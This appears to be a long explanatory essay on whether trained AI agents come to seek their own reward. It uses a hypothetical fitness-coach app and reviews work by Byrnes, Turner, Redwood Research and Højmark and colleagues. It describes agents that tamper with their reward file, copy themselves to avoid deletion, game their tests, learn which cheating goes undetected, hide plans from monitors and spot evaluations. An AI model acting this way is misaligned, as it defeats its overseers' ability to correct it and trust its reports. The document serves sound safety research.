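If the coach writes the highest possible reward into the file and then does nothing, the woman loses only her coaching, and she can install a different app. In Cohen and colleagues' argument, the serious harm comes afterwards, when the agent acts to keep that reward in place.

Whether the coach would act to protect its future rewards depends first on its time horizon. Suppose the maximum reward is 2 a day, and each day there is a 10% chance that the woman deletes the idle coach, which ends its rewards. The coach could eliminate this risk, perhaps by copying itself to other machines or keeping her away from her phone.

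| Discount factor | Return if it overwrites and stops | Return if it also prevents deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 2,000 |

Protection can increase a coach's return a hundredfold if the coach is maximizing reward over years, but it adds nothing if only today's reward counts. Deletion is also a realistic danger, since users have an obvious reason to delete a coach that has stopped coaching.

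Without a limit on its reward, the coach can always gain by writing a larger number, and might even want more memory to store it. A daily limit of 2 removes that incentive, but the figures in the table already include this limit, and the coach still has a motive to prevent deletion. Bostrom's tokens instead limit the total reward over all time. Once the AI has received the first token, it can gain at most another 1% by protecting its supply.

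The agent also has to regard being switched off as a loss. If the coach tries to maximise its average reward over the days it runs, its average is 2 whether it runs for a week or a century. The usual return instead adds up rewards, so the coach loses all later rewards if it is deleted.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau treated this formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the paper that introduced the delusion box. Their agents are idealised planners that choose whichever action has the highest expected utility. A reinforcement learning agent uses the box to make itself see the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. Since every step now brings the same reward, r_max, the agent's expected total is

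r_max × (expected number of steps before something alters its program)

An agent that can use a box to make up its own observations, and so give itself the maximum reward at every step, can increase its total reward only by lasting longer. Ring and Orseau describe such an agent as a mere survival agent, which tries only to avoid states where its program might change. They argue that agents seeking a particular observation, or accurate predictions, would end up the same way. An agent that seeks knowledge would have little use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

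An agent can survive without violence, and in a quiet environment it might do best to sit still. The result gives the deluded agent a reason to deal with threats, and how much harm follows depends on whether those threats include people and on what the agent can do about them.

### Weak and strong drives

An agent may want reward and also want other things. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, a desire for higher reward other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, a desire for higher reward and nothing else. He suggests that almost everyone would like to feel good but also cares about something else.

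He expects the weak drive in artificial agents that plan with a learned model. An unexpected reward makes such an agent value whatever it was thinking about. Sometimes this might be the reward signal itself, but the agent would also come to value food, friendship and other things. If so, he hopes that these other concerns, together with a design that makes the agent cautious, could prevent a catastrophe.

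A weak desire for reward can still determine what the agent does if the available reward is large enough. Suppose the coach gives 99% of its weight to the woman's health, scored 1 if she improves and 0 if she doesn't, and 1% to the stored reward. Coaching is worth 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.7 = 1.007. Overwriting the file with 1,000 is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the coach neglects her. If the maximum reward is 2, overwriting is worth only 0.02 and the coach keeps coaching. It also matters what else the agent cares about. An agent with a weak desire for reward that otherwise cared only about collecting step data would have no more interest in her health than an agent that wanted only reward.

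### Fitness-seeking systems

One commenter on *Reward button alignment* thought deliberately training AIs to seek reward might be temporarily safer than risking AIs that scheme for long-term goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) examines this trade-off for current language models and their successors. *Fitness-seekers* are AIs that want to do well by the standards that training and evaluation select for. They may want reward in the current episode (one complete attempt at a task), reinforcement of each action, or for developers to deploy them. The analysis, which Redwood Research calls speculative, also covers AIs that only partly have these motives.

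An agent that wants only reward is often much easier to satisfy than a schemer that hides a long-term goal requiring control of the whole world. Developers can give the reward-seeking agent a high score while giving up almost nothing. Separate copies of it may also have little reason to help each other. A copy that wants reward for its own episode would report another copy's cheating if that earned it a reward. It also tends to cheat early and visibly instead of waiting for years, because its chance to score is now.

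Redwood Research nevertheless identifies four routes to disaster.

| Route | How it could happen | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Potemkin work | The AI works well only where someone might check, so safety research looks sound but isn't | Better reward signals, and honest descriptions of what earns reward |
| Instability | One copy adopts an ambitious goal during use and passes it on through shared memory or messages | Limits on communication between copies, and repeated checks of their motives |
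| Manipulation | Another person or AI promises the reward that the AI wants | Satisfying the AI, and training it to respond only to its developers' incentives |
| Outcome enforcement | A very capable AI finds that seizing its reward is more reliable than trusting people | Using early misbehaviour as evidence for slower and more careful development |

Potemkin work and outcome enforcement are larger-scale versions of the reward button's first and second failures, respectively. Potemkin work is especially worrying because progress in making AI safe is harder to measure than progress in making it more capable, so sloppy work may hold back safety more. These systems are attractive because a high score is enough to motivate them, but this also exposes them to manipulation by anyone who can credibly offer one.

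The developers could also have one copy monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own reward has no direct reason to conceal the other copy's misconduct, although it might if it expected that copy to take over and reward it later. In another proposal, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the reward, so that it is still following instructions when it does. Redwood Research does not expect any of these measures to control a vastly superhuman fitness-seeker.

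The mitigation most specific to these systems is *satiation*, which means giving the AI most of what it wants for as long as it appears to behave. Suppose a coach cares only about today's reward, which can be at most 2. Tampering with the file earns it 2, or 0 if the developers catch it. If honest coaching earns 1.7, the developers have to catch more than 15% of attempts for tampering to earn less on average. If they give 1.9 for every day on which they see nothing wrong, catching just over 5% is enough.

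The higher reward makes the coach safer but gives it less reason to work. Redwood Research acknowledges that satiation could make AIs less useful, and hopes that an AI with some wish to help would focus fully on helping once it had enough reward. A coach that wanted only reward would have no such wish. With a flat reward of 1.9 a day, it would leave the file alone, but it would also have no reason to send the woman another message.

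## Which of these goals does training produce?

A flat reward of 1.9 a day influences a coach only if the coach wants reward. Developers write the reward function and the learning algorithm, but they don't directly write the agent's goals, which result from training. Researchers disagree about which goals training usually produces, and much of the disagreement is about what a single reward does to an agent.

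### The button and the wire

The rule that raised the coach's estimate from 15 to 15.02 was

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of doing or being in s, r is the new reward, s′ is whatever follows, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the error that the rule corrects.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it presses a red button. A wire behind the button carries the reward signal to the learning algorithm. Shorting the wire would deliver a reward of 10, but the agent has never tried it. Let α be 0.5, and suppose no later reward follows, so V(s′) is always 0.

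| Event | Calculation | Value of pressing the button | Value of shorting the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second press | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Third press | 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) | 0.875 | 0 |
| The agent shorts the wire once | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) | 0.875 | 5 |

An agent that chooses the action with the higher estimate will keep pressing the button and not touch the wire, even though the wire gives ten times as much reward. If it tries the wire once, its estimate for the wire will rise above its estimate for the button. Byrnes, who used this example in a discussion with a reader, therefore calls wireheading an attractor. An agent that has tried it will want to do it again, as with an addictive drug, but won't necessarily want to try it in the first place.

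He thinks this holds even if the agent understands the wiring perfectly and wires up similar buttons for its own projects. The agent can predict that shorting the wire would send a large number to the learning algorithm, but it judges that plan with its current value function, which favours a working button. From its point of view, shorting the wire would ruin the button and change the agent so that it no longer cared about buttons.

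The table leaves out two complications, generalisation and random exploration. Real value functions generalise, so an agent that likes pressing the button might also like watching a video of someone pressing it. Byrnes expects that an agent that keeps learning will correct this mistake, because the video brings no reward. If the agent initially valued the video at 0.875, one viewing would lower that value to about 0.44. Many learning algorithms also make an agent try things at random. If this agent had a 1% chance of shorting the wire on each turn, the chance that it had never done so after 300 turns would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Whether the agent becomes a wireheader then depends on how it explores, and hardly at all on its initial preferences.

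### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues more generally that reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. One of his examples is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see my friends", "the pizza shop is nearby" and "the slice is near my mouth, so I should take a bite". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too. Turner accepts this as one route to reward-seeking but doesn't see why it should be the usual one.

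He blames the word "reward" for much of the confusion and suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a robot has learned to put rubbish in a bin because someone pressed a cognition-updater button each time it did so, and it then discovers what the button does. Pressing the button itself would make the robot more inclined to press buttons, and nothing in its past has given it a reason to want that. An intelligent robot that cares about rubbish even has a reason to avoid the button, since a robot obsessed with buttons would stop tidying up.

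Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets its reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. He also makes the same comparison with evolution as Cohen's critics do.

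Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent explores everything. Turner points out that if this condition held for people, anyone's learning algorithm would eventually lead them to travel across the world to take cocaine. A real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so he thinks we can learn little about real agents from the theorems.

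These arguments show that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but they don't show that it's unlikely. Turner concedes that intelligent agents will probably have some weaker desire for reward, as many people do. If the agent might hit the button by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences.

### Objections and revisions

One objection in the comments on the essay was that the answer depends on the type of agent. If a programmer builds an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, then reward is its target by construction. Another commenter expected the most capable agents to plan with a model and explore creatively, which would make them much more likely to stumble on something like wireheading. The commenter noted that people keep inventing new ways to do it. Both objections apply to the kind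 of coach that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's thesis, which it considers more obvious but less interesting, that a system trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. It also points out that reinforcement learning researchers are trying to build systems that do maximise a reward function. Turner's argument applies to particular algorithms, and those researchers can look for others.

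Turner has since revised the essay. He originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. He added his note limiting the essay to model-free methods in 2023. In a later retrospective he still called the essay his most important post of 2022, but he had become less interested in predicting which values would form inside a trained agent, because he expected the most important systems to be language models equipped with tools. He recounts in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that he drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, before deciding to reply that language models' cheating was specification gaming.

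Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the essay in a review, retracted the review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks Turner was right that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. But he considers various forms of reward-seeking "very likely", and cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tests as a real example. He and Turner agree about most of the mechanism but expect training to produce different agents.

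### Cookies and clouds

The opposing argument is that a capable agent will learn what causes its reward, and may then come to want that cause and lose interest in everything else. Byrnes was unsure whether to believe this, so in 2025 he wrote a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, both representing his own intuitions. They discuss agents that, like the human brain, plan with a learned model of the world and judge plans with a learned value function.

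The pessimist begins with a machine that gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You want the cookies, but you don't start to care about clouds. If you could break into the machine and take the cookies without any bad consequences, you would stop paying attention to clouds. An agent rewarded for helping people might similarly lose interest in helping as soon as it could reach the reward button.

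The optimist replies with a different story, in which someone secretly puts a device in your brain's reward system and activates it by remote control whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You come to enjoy looking at wispy clouds. If the person later explains what they did, you don't immediately stop enjoying the clouds, and you don't necessarily want to seize the remote control.

The goal depends on what the learner notices just before the reward. A cookie is visible and reliably comes right before the pleasure, so the learner attaches most of the value to it. The remote control is hidden, so the learner comes to value the clouds instead. If the fitness app displayed a gold star a moment before each reward, the coach might come to want gold stars. If the reward arrived without any signal while the woman was out walking, the coach would be more likely to value the walk. Byrnes's optimist therefore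 proposes that supervisors pause the agent after it sends an email, read and score the email, and deliver the reward as the agent resumes. To the agent, the reward seems to follow directly from sending a good email.

The debate also changed Byrnes's mind about agents that have explored everything. He had assumed that such an agent would want only reward, because its value function would predict reward perfectly. The optimist objects that if recharging batteries under certain conditions always earns the most reward, the agent could want to recharge batteries under those conditions instead. An agent with that goal would behave the same as one that wanted only reward in the training environment, but differently in a new environment where wireheading was possible.

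### Would a smarter agent look past the button?

The reader who discussed the wire with Byrnes thought Byrnes's position was too delicate. The reader argued that a very simple agent would be satisfied with a video of the button, a slightly smarter one would care about the real button, and a still smarter one would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. The reader asked how a designer could get the agent to stop at exactly the right level of reality. The reader suggested that people mostly stop at the right level because evolution did a great deal of learning for us, and that an agent that learned only from its own rewards would drift towards wireheading.

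Byrnes answered with his example of the addictive drug that people understand and still refuse to try. He calls such a refusal *deliberate incomplete exploration*. The agent leaves part of its environment unexplored because it knows that exploring it would change what it wants. In the table, the value of the wire stays at 0 as long as the agent prevents it from being updated.

This answers the claim that intelligence alone leads to wireheading. But it only helps if the agent has acquired a goal worth protecting and can recognise what would corrupt it, and Byrnes's pessimist doubts both. Much of the agent's learning happens before it is clever enough to plan around its own future desires. The path to a bad goal may also be gradual, with flattery leading to manipulation and then to control, so that there is no obvious first step for the agent to refuse.

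An agent can drift towards a loophole without looking for one. Suppose the coach suggests a walk, and the woman happens to hang her tracker from a loose strap on her rucksack. The swinging tracker records 1,000 extra steps, so the reward is 0.1 higher than expected. The coach's estimate for walks with a rucksack rises, and it suggests them more often. Later accidents may raise its estimate for looser straps in the same way. At each stage, the coach plans only for what it already values, but its values keep moving towards whatever earns too much reward, which could eventually include putting the tracker in a paint shaker.

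### Learning not to get caught

Byrnes's final argument is about cheating that supervisors sometimes miss. Suppose the coach can edit the woman's step log. When it adds 20,000 steps, the designer always notices and sets the reward to −10, but when it adds 1,000 steps to an ordinary day, nobody notices, and the reward is 1.8 instead of 1.7.

| How the coach classifies its edits | Learned value | Choice |
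|---|---|---|
| All edits together, half of them large | (−10 + 1.8)/2 = −4.1 | Honest coaching, at 1.7 |
| Large edits separately | −10 | Honest coaching, at 1.7 |
| Small edits separately | 1.8 | Small edits |

Punishment works at first because the coach doesn't distinguish between edits that are punished and edits that aren't. But the coach benefits from learning the difference, and each further punishment helps it do so. It has then learned which kinds of cheating go unpunished, instead of learning not to cheat as the designer intended. Setting traps for the coach would teach it this more precisely, unless it couldn't tell the traps from real opportunities to cheat.

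The coach may find small edits attractive and large edits unattractive without thinking about getting caught, just as someone might like one food and dislike another. Byrnes considers three attitudes the agent could have to human feedback: it cares about it explicitly, cares about it implicitly in this way, or hardly cares about it. He thinks the third is implausible and the first is avoidable. The implicit kind is the best that designers can hope for, and he still considers it very bad.

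He therefore concludes that if reward functions that depend only on outward behaviour produce powerful brain-like agents at all, those agents will scheme, meaning they will pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. This supports the pessimist's conclusion without relying on the cookie argument, because an agent can end up deceiving its supervisors without wanting reward as such. The argument remains a thought experiment, and it requires that supervisors keep missing some kinds of misbehaviour and that the agent can learn which kinds they miss.

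### A goal that is neither reward nor the function

Training can also leave an agent with a goal that merely happened to fit the rewards it received. The usual example of this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, is an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

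These agents were neither reward-seeking nor function-pursuing, since running past the coin brought no reward and scored nothing on the reward function. In training, an agent whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was the far end would have received the same reward on every level, so no update could favour one over the other. If the coin had been elsewhere on 2% of levels, the agent heading for the far end could have lost reward on at most those 2%, a small difference but one that would have allowed updates to favour the agent whose goal was the coin.

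A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton thought Byrnes had paid too little attention to this problem and too much to specification gaming. The commenter argued that a powerful agent would probably learn some complicated stand-in for reward, which would lead to strange results in unfamiliar situations. The commenter found this more realistic than an agent forcing people to give positive feedback.

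Byrnes replied that such errors usually correct themselves in an agent that never stops learning. Suppose the coach that kept suggesting walks to a woman with a broken ankle values that suggestion at 1.7, but days on which it makes the suggestion bring a reward of only 0.8. If we again look at one day at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate falls to 1.25, then 1.03, then 0.91. If an early night would have earned 1.0, the coach changes its advice after three bad days. The CoinRun agents couldn't correct their errors this way because the researchers tested them without further training.

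He also thinks that good learning algorithms find unlikely ways to trigger their reward function. In the last 100,000 years, humans have invented ice cream, video games and social media, which all strongly activate innate rewards that our ancestors already had. On this view, continued learning moves an agent away from accidental goals and towards the reward function as written. The fitness coach would make fewer useless suggestions and become more interested in the paint shaker.

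Byrnes makes two exceptions. Learning can't correct an agent's irreversible actions, such as editing the reward function or copying itself to another computer. It also can't correct a belief about something the agent deliberately avoids trying. The commenter considers these exceptions too narrow. Someone may conclude that computer programs could suffer and deserve concern, but she won't receive any reward in everyday life that shows whether that extension of her values was right. An agent capable enough to need such conclusions would also resist further changes to its goals. Byrnes agrees that no reward function could reliably judge an agent all the way up to superintelligence. They mainly disagree about which problem will arise first.

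### When does reward-seeking emerge?

Researchers have more recently tried to predict when training will favour each motive. The *behavioral selection model*, proposed in 2025, treats motives somewhat like traits under natural selection. A way of thinking that tends to come with high reward becomes more common during training. Several motives can come with high reward at once, and a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that motives that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can produce radically different behaviour afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them.

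*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. In the model, an agent attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by relying on a skill specific to the task. Training increases the use of whichever approach earns more reward. Each skill also improves with practice, and what the agent learns on one task may transfer to others.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates this prediction. Suppose that reward-seeking attempts, in which the agent reasons about reward, succeed 80% of the time and other attempts 60%, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 80/60. If one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at the start, half are after 24 rounds. But the agent mostly practices succeeding without reasoning about reward. If those ordinary attempts succeed equally often after ten rounds, the odds of reward-seeking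 have grown only 18-fold, and it stays below 2% of attempts.

If the agent trains on three tasks at once, each task needs its own skill, but the habit of working out what earns reward helps with all three and transfers completely. The odds that an attempt is reward-seeking then grow by a factor of (80/60)³ each round. After the same ten rounds, they have grown about 5,600-fold, and 85% of attempts are reward-seeking.

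*Physics of RL* uses more careful equations and simulations and also finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed, and this relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as ordinary skills. A commenter pointed out that abilities other than reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, also transfer well. Nobody has yet tested the model on real training, and *Physics of RL* proposes doing so with small language models whose skills researchers can measure and adjust.

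If the prediction is right, a coach trained only to suggest walks is less likely to become reward-seeking than the general assistant that Silver and Sutton describe. That assistant would improve one person's fitness and teach another Spanish, with a different reward function each time, so it would benefit much more than the coach from working out what it will be rewarded for.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* contrasts reasoning about the grading process with merely taking actions that lead to high reward. It leaves open whether the agent thinks about what a grader wants, what will change its own parameters or which number is in a memory location. In the comments, Byrnes asked about an agent rewarded on heart rate, sleep and steps, which might wirehead, game the specification or coach the user as intended. He took the paper to be separating wireheading from the other two. The reply was that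 even the intended coaching is "perfectly consistent with a reward-seeker".

Byrnes objected that this mixes up whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change.

| | Treats grading as something it can change | Treats grading as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Prepares in secret to seize its stored reward | Prepares in secret to force the woman to exercise |
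| Does not plan ahead | Happens to wirehead a little, gets rewarded and does it more | Happens to game the formula a little, gets rewarded and does it more |

A coach that works out what the formula R rewards could count as reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*, but this report would call it function-pursuing. The paper's toy model therefore predicts when agents will start to reason about how they are graded, but not whether they will then pursue the formula or the stored number.

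### Language models start with habits

The button-pressing agent began with every value at 0, whereas a language model has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human writing when reinforcement learning begins. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026, that this is why chatbots follow instructions more or less sensibly. A pretrained model produces the text it predicts will come next without any reward having taught it to want that, unlike a person, who imitates someone because she wants to. He warns against drawing conclusions from these models about agents that learn mainly from reward. He also thinks his argument about scheming would apply to future language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning.

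A model's initial tendencies can also affect what it learns from the rewards in reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first receive the reinforcement and crowd out the rest. In the calculation above, reward-seeking on a single task started at one attempt in 1,000 and was still below 2% after ten rounds. It would have reached 48% if it had started at one in 20. Two developers using the same reward function could therefore get models with different motives if they pretrained them on different text.

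It isn't clear which motive today's models have acquired. Turner (TurnTrout) grants that reasoning models optimise for things such as passing the tests, but he doesn't count this as optimising for reward. A commenter on *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* thinks that o3 wants to "solve the task", and adds that such a motive could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward.

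### Shaping motives directly

In most systems the reward depends only on readings or behaviour, so an honest coach gets the same score as one that is careful not to get caught. One proposal is to make the reward also depend on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes that human kindness works this way. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines an all-powerful being offering him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant, as real and immediate as stubbing a toe.

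A monitoring program could examine an AI agent's internal workings and lower the reward when it found a plan to deceive someone. But training would then also reward the agent for thinking in ways that the monitor fails to recognise. Suppose the coach's reward falls by 4 whenever the monitor detects that it is planning a small edit to the step log. The edit is then worth 1.8 − 4p on average, where p is the chance of detection, and honest coaching is worth 1.7. Honest coaching is worth more as long as the monitor detects more than 2.5% of such plans. But if the coach happens to represent the plan in a way that the monitor detects only 1% of the time, the edit is worth 1.76, and training reinforces both the edit and the way of thinking that hides it.

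People do something similar when they avoid thinking about suffering they find too painful. Byrnes acknowledges the problem but thinks it is too early to call it unsolvable, since people remain reasonably kind despite it. Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for a powerful agent, and reading the agent's thoughts is not enough to make a reward safe. Curiosity rewards, for example, also depend on the agent's internal state, but Byrnes thinks they make the safety problem worse.

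The other proposal is to stop shaping the agent's desires before they fit the reward function too closely. Byrnes calls too much shaping *over-sculpting* and too little *under-sculpting*. An over-sculpted agent has learned to value the errors in its reward function. To prevent this, a designer could set the learning rate for the value function to 0 after a certain time. If the agent with the button stopped learning after three presses, the wire would keep its value of 0 even if the agent later shorted it by accident, because the update would give 0 + 0 × (10 − 0) = 0.

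Stopping early also preserves every mistake the agent has made so far. A coach whose desires froze before the woman broke her ankle would never learn from its useless suggestions to go for a walk. Its values would depend heavily on which experiences happened to come first, and it would have to apply them to situations its training never covered. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at once is too crude to work.

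He is more hopeful about stopping them selectively. In his account of human compassion, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present, and stops updating what it has learned when they are absent. This is why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, even though they could often get away with it. A designer could similarly let the coach revise its idea of a good outcome only on days when a doctor has examined the woman. The shaking machine could then run for months without the coach learning to prefer it. But the coach would have only a few examinations to learn from, and if they all took place while she was training for a marathon, it might still recommend long runs when she was eighty.

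## How could an observer tell which goal the agent has?

Whatever a developer does to shape the coach's goal, somebody still has to find out which goal it ended up with. An observer cannot tell from the coach's record during training, however long that record is.

### Why ordinary days reveal nothing

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the coach is reward-seeking or function-pursuing. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of behaviour changes the odds as follows:

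new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | reward-seeking) / P(behaviour | function-pursuing)

If both agents would suggest a lunchtime walk on 80% of ordinary days, each suggestion multiplies the observer's odds between the two goals by 0.8/0.8 = 1, so even a year of suggestions leaves those odds unchanged. Bad behaviour is no more informative as long as the stored reward equals R's output, since both agents would then use the shaking machine if they could.

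*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar problem with language models that try to get a high score from their *grader*, the automated process that scores their output. Such a model behaves just like one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More training of the same kind may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward already gets a high reward, so there is nothing for training to penalise.

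The training record may not even show whether the results were good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers language models that earn reward when an automatic checker accepts their answers. Even a monitor with access to everything training produces, including the model's parameters, answers and scores, could not tell which accepted answers were wrong, because the same record fits different assumptions about which ones were correct. This result assumes that the record contains no information about correctness apart from the checker's verdicts. In the coach's case, a log of 9,000-step days could come from a woman who walks a lot or from a machine that shakes her tracker. A doctor's examination could settle that, but it still wouldn't reveal which goal the coach has.

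### Four tests for the fitness coach

To learn more, the observer has to break a link in the causal chain from the woman's health to the stored reward. Telling a reward-seeking agent from a function-pursuing one requires breaking the link between R's output and the stored reward. Telling a function-pursuing agent from one that cares about the woman's health requires breaking a link between her health and the readings.

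Here are four ways to do this without putting her at much risk. In each case, the agent learns about the change in advance.

- *Unrecorded week:* the agent may send 20 messages over the next fortnight, and the phone will not store any rewards during the first week.
- *Override:* if the agent sends no messages tomorrow, an overseer will set the stored reward to 3. The formula stays the same.
- *Rewrite:* someone offers to replace R with a function that returns 1,000 whatever the readings are.
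- *Faulty tracker:* the tracker mistakes knitting for walking, and an evening of knitting adds 5,000 steps.

| The agent's goal | Unrecorded week | Override | Rewrite | Faulty tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stored reward | Saves its messages for the second week | Sends nothing | Accepts | Suggests knitting |
| High value of the function as written | Sends messages in both weeks | Coaches | Refuses or is indifferent | Suggests knitting |
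| The woman's health | Sends messages in both weeks | Coaches | Refuses or is indifferent | Suggests a walk and reports the fault |

The limit on messages makes the unrecorded first week a better test, because each message a reward-seeking coach sends that week leaves it one fewer for the recorded week. Without the limit, the coach would gain nothing by coaching in the first week, but it would lose nothing either, so it might coach anyway.

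In the override test, the reward-seeking coach compares a stored reward of 3 for silence with 1.7 for coaching. The function-pursuing coach compares 0.9 for silence with 1.7 for coaching, because R still depends on the readings. If the reward-seeking coach would go silent with probability 0.9 and the function-pursuing coach, through some malfunction, with probability 0.05, then a silent day multiplies the odds that the coach is reward-seeking by 18. An observer who started with even odds would be about 95% sure that it was.

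A refusal in the rewrite test counts against reward-seeking, but it doesn't show that the coach cares about the woman, because a function-pursuing coach with enough foresight would also refuse. An observer can use the faulty tracker to tell a function-pursuing coach from one that cares about her health. Knitting adds 0.5 to R, while a walk of 1,000 steps adds only 0.1, so only an agent that cares about something beyond the readings would prefer the walk. But a reward-seeking coach would also suggest knitting, so the tracker can't distinguish it from a function-pursuing one.

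The observer can distinguish all three goals in a single day by combining the override with the faulty tracker. On an otherwise ordinary day, the stored reward would be 3 for silence, 2.2 for knitting and 1.8 for a walk, while R would be 0.9, 2.2 and 1.8 respectively. The reward-seeking coach therefore sends nothing, the function-pursuing coach suggests knitting, and the coach that cares about her health suggests a walk.

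### What can spoil a test

These predictions assume the coach believes the situation is what it appears to be. Suppose a reward-seeking coach suspects that the overseer's offer is a trap and that the developers will delete any coach that accepts it. Accepting gains it 3 − 1.7 = 1.3 today. Deletion would deprive it of all its rewards from tomorrow on, which are worth 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. It should decline if it puts the chance of a trap above 1.3/15.3, or about 8.5%.

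The observer then learns very little when the coach passes. If suspicion lowers the reward-seeking coach's chance of going silent from 0.9 to 0.1, another day of coaching barely changes the odds that the coach is reward-seeking, multiplying them by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

Some language models have suspected such tests. When Højmark and colleagues gave models conflicting preferences in a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It therefore passed a test of reward-seeking even though it was seeking reward. Another model took the grader's stated preference for a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

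An agent may also have instrumental reasons to behave well. A coach that wanted to be on as many phones as possible might seek a high stored reward for now so that the developers wouldn't retrain it. Redwood Research warns that developers who notice misaligned behaviour may not know whether their AI wants to score well or is a schemer that needs to score well for now. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for both. The two would act differently once the graders could no longer help or hinder the schemer's goal, but by then it could be too late to correct the schemer.

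Some agents have never encountered anything like the test and cannot use the information it provides. HeartSteps, for example, has no input for information about an overseer's plans. A coach that merely had a habit of suggesting lunchtime walks would keep suggesting them in all four tests, so its behaviour would match the bottom row of the table. Before concluding that a coach cares about the woman, the observer should check that the coach understood what had changed, for example by asking it to predict the stored reward.

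The coach can also learn the behaviour during the test that is meant to detect it. Suppose a coach values a silent day at 0.9 and happens to send nothing on the day of the override. With a learning rate of 0.5, and looking at one day at a time, its estimate rises to 0.9 + 0.5 × (3 − 0.9) = 1.95. It now prefers silence to coaching, which it values at 1.7, whatever it wanted before. The observer should therefore switch off learning during the test or rely on the coach's first response.

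### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid several of these problems by changing a model's beliefs instead of telling it something new in a prompt. They trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented a claim about the grader as established fact. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, not how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

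Their early experiments described one party's preferences at a time, and the results were misleading. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a coach that cared about the woman might assume that she wanted evening walks if it learned that R had started to reward them.

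The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy to believe the opposite. If p₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

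Δ = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the comparison useful when a model already uses comprehensions nearly always or nearly never.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preferences. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing tendency to favor the grader. That may be right, but an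 observer with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that its results needed such an explanation.

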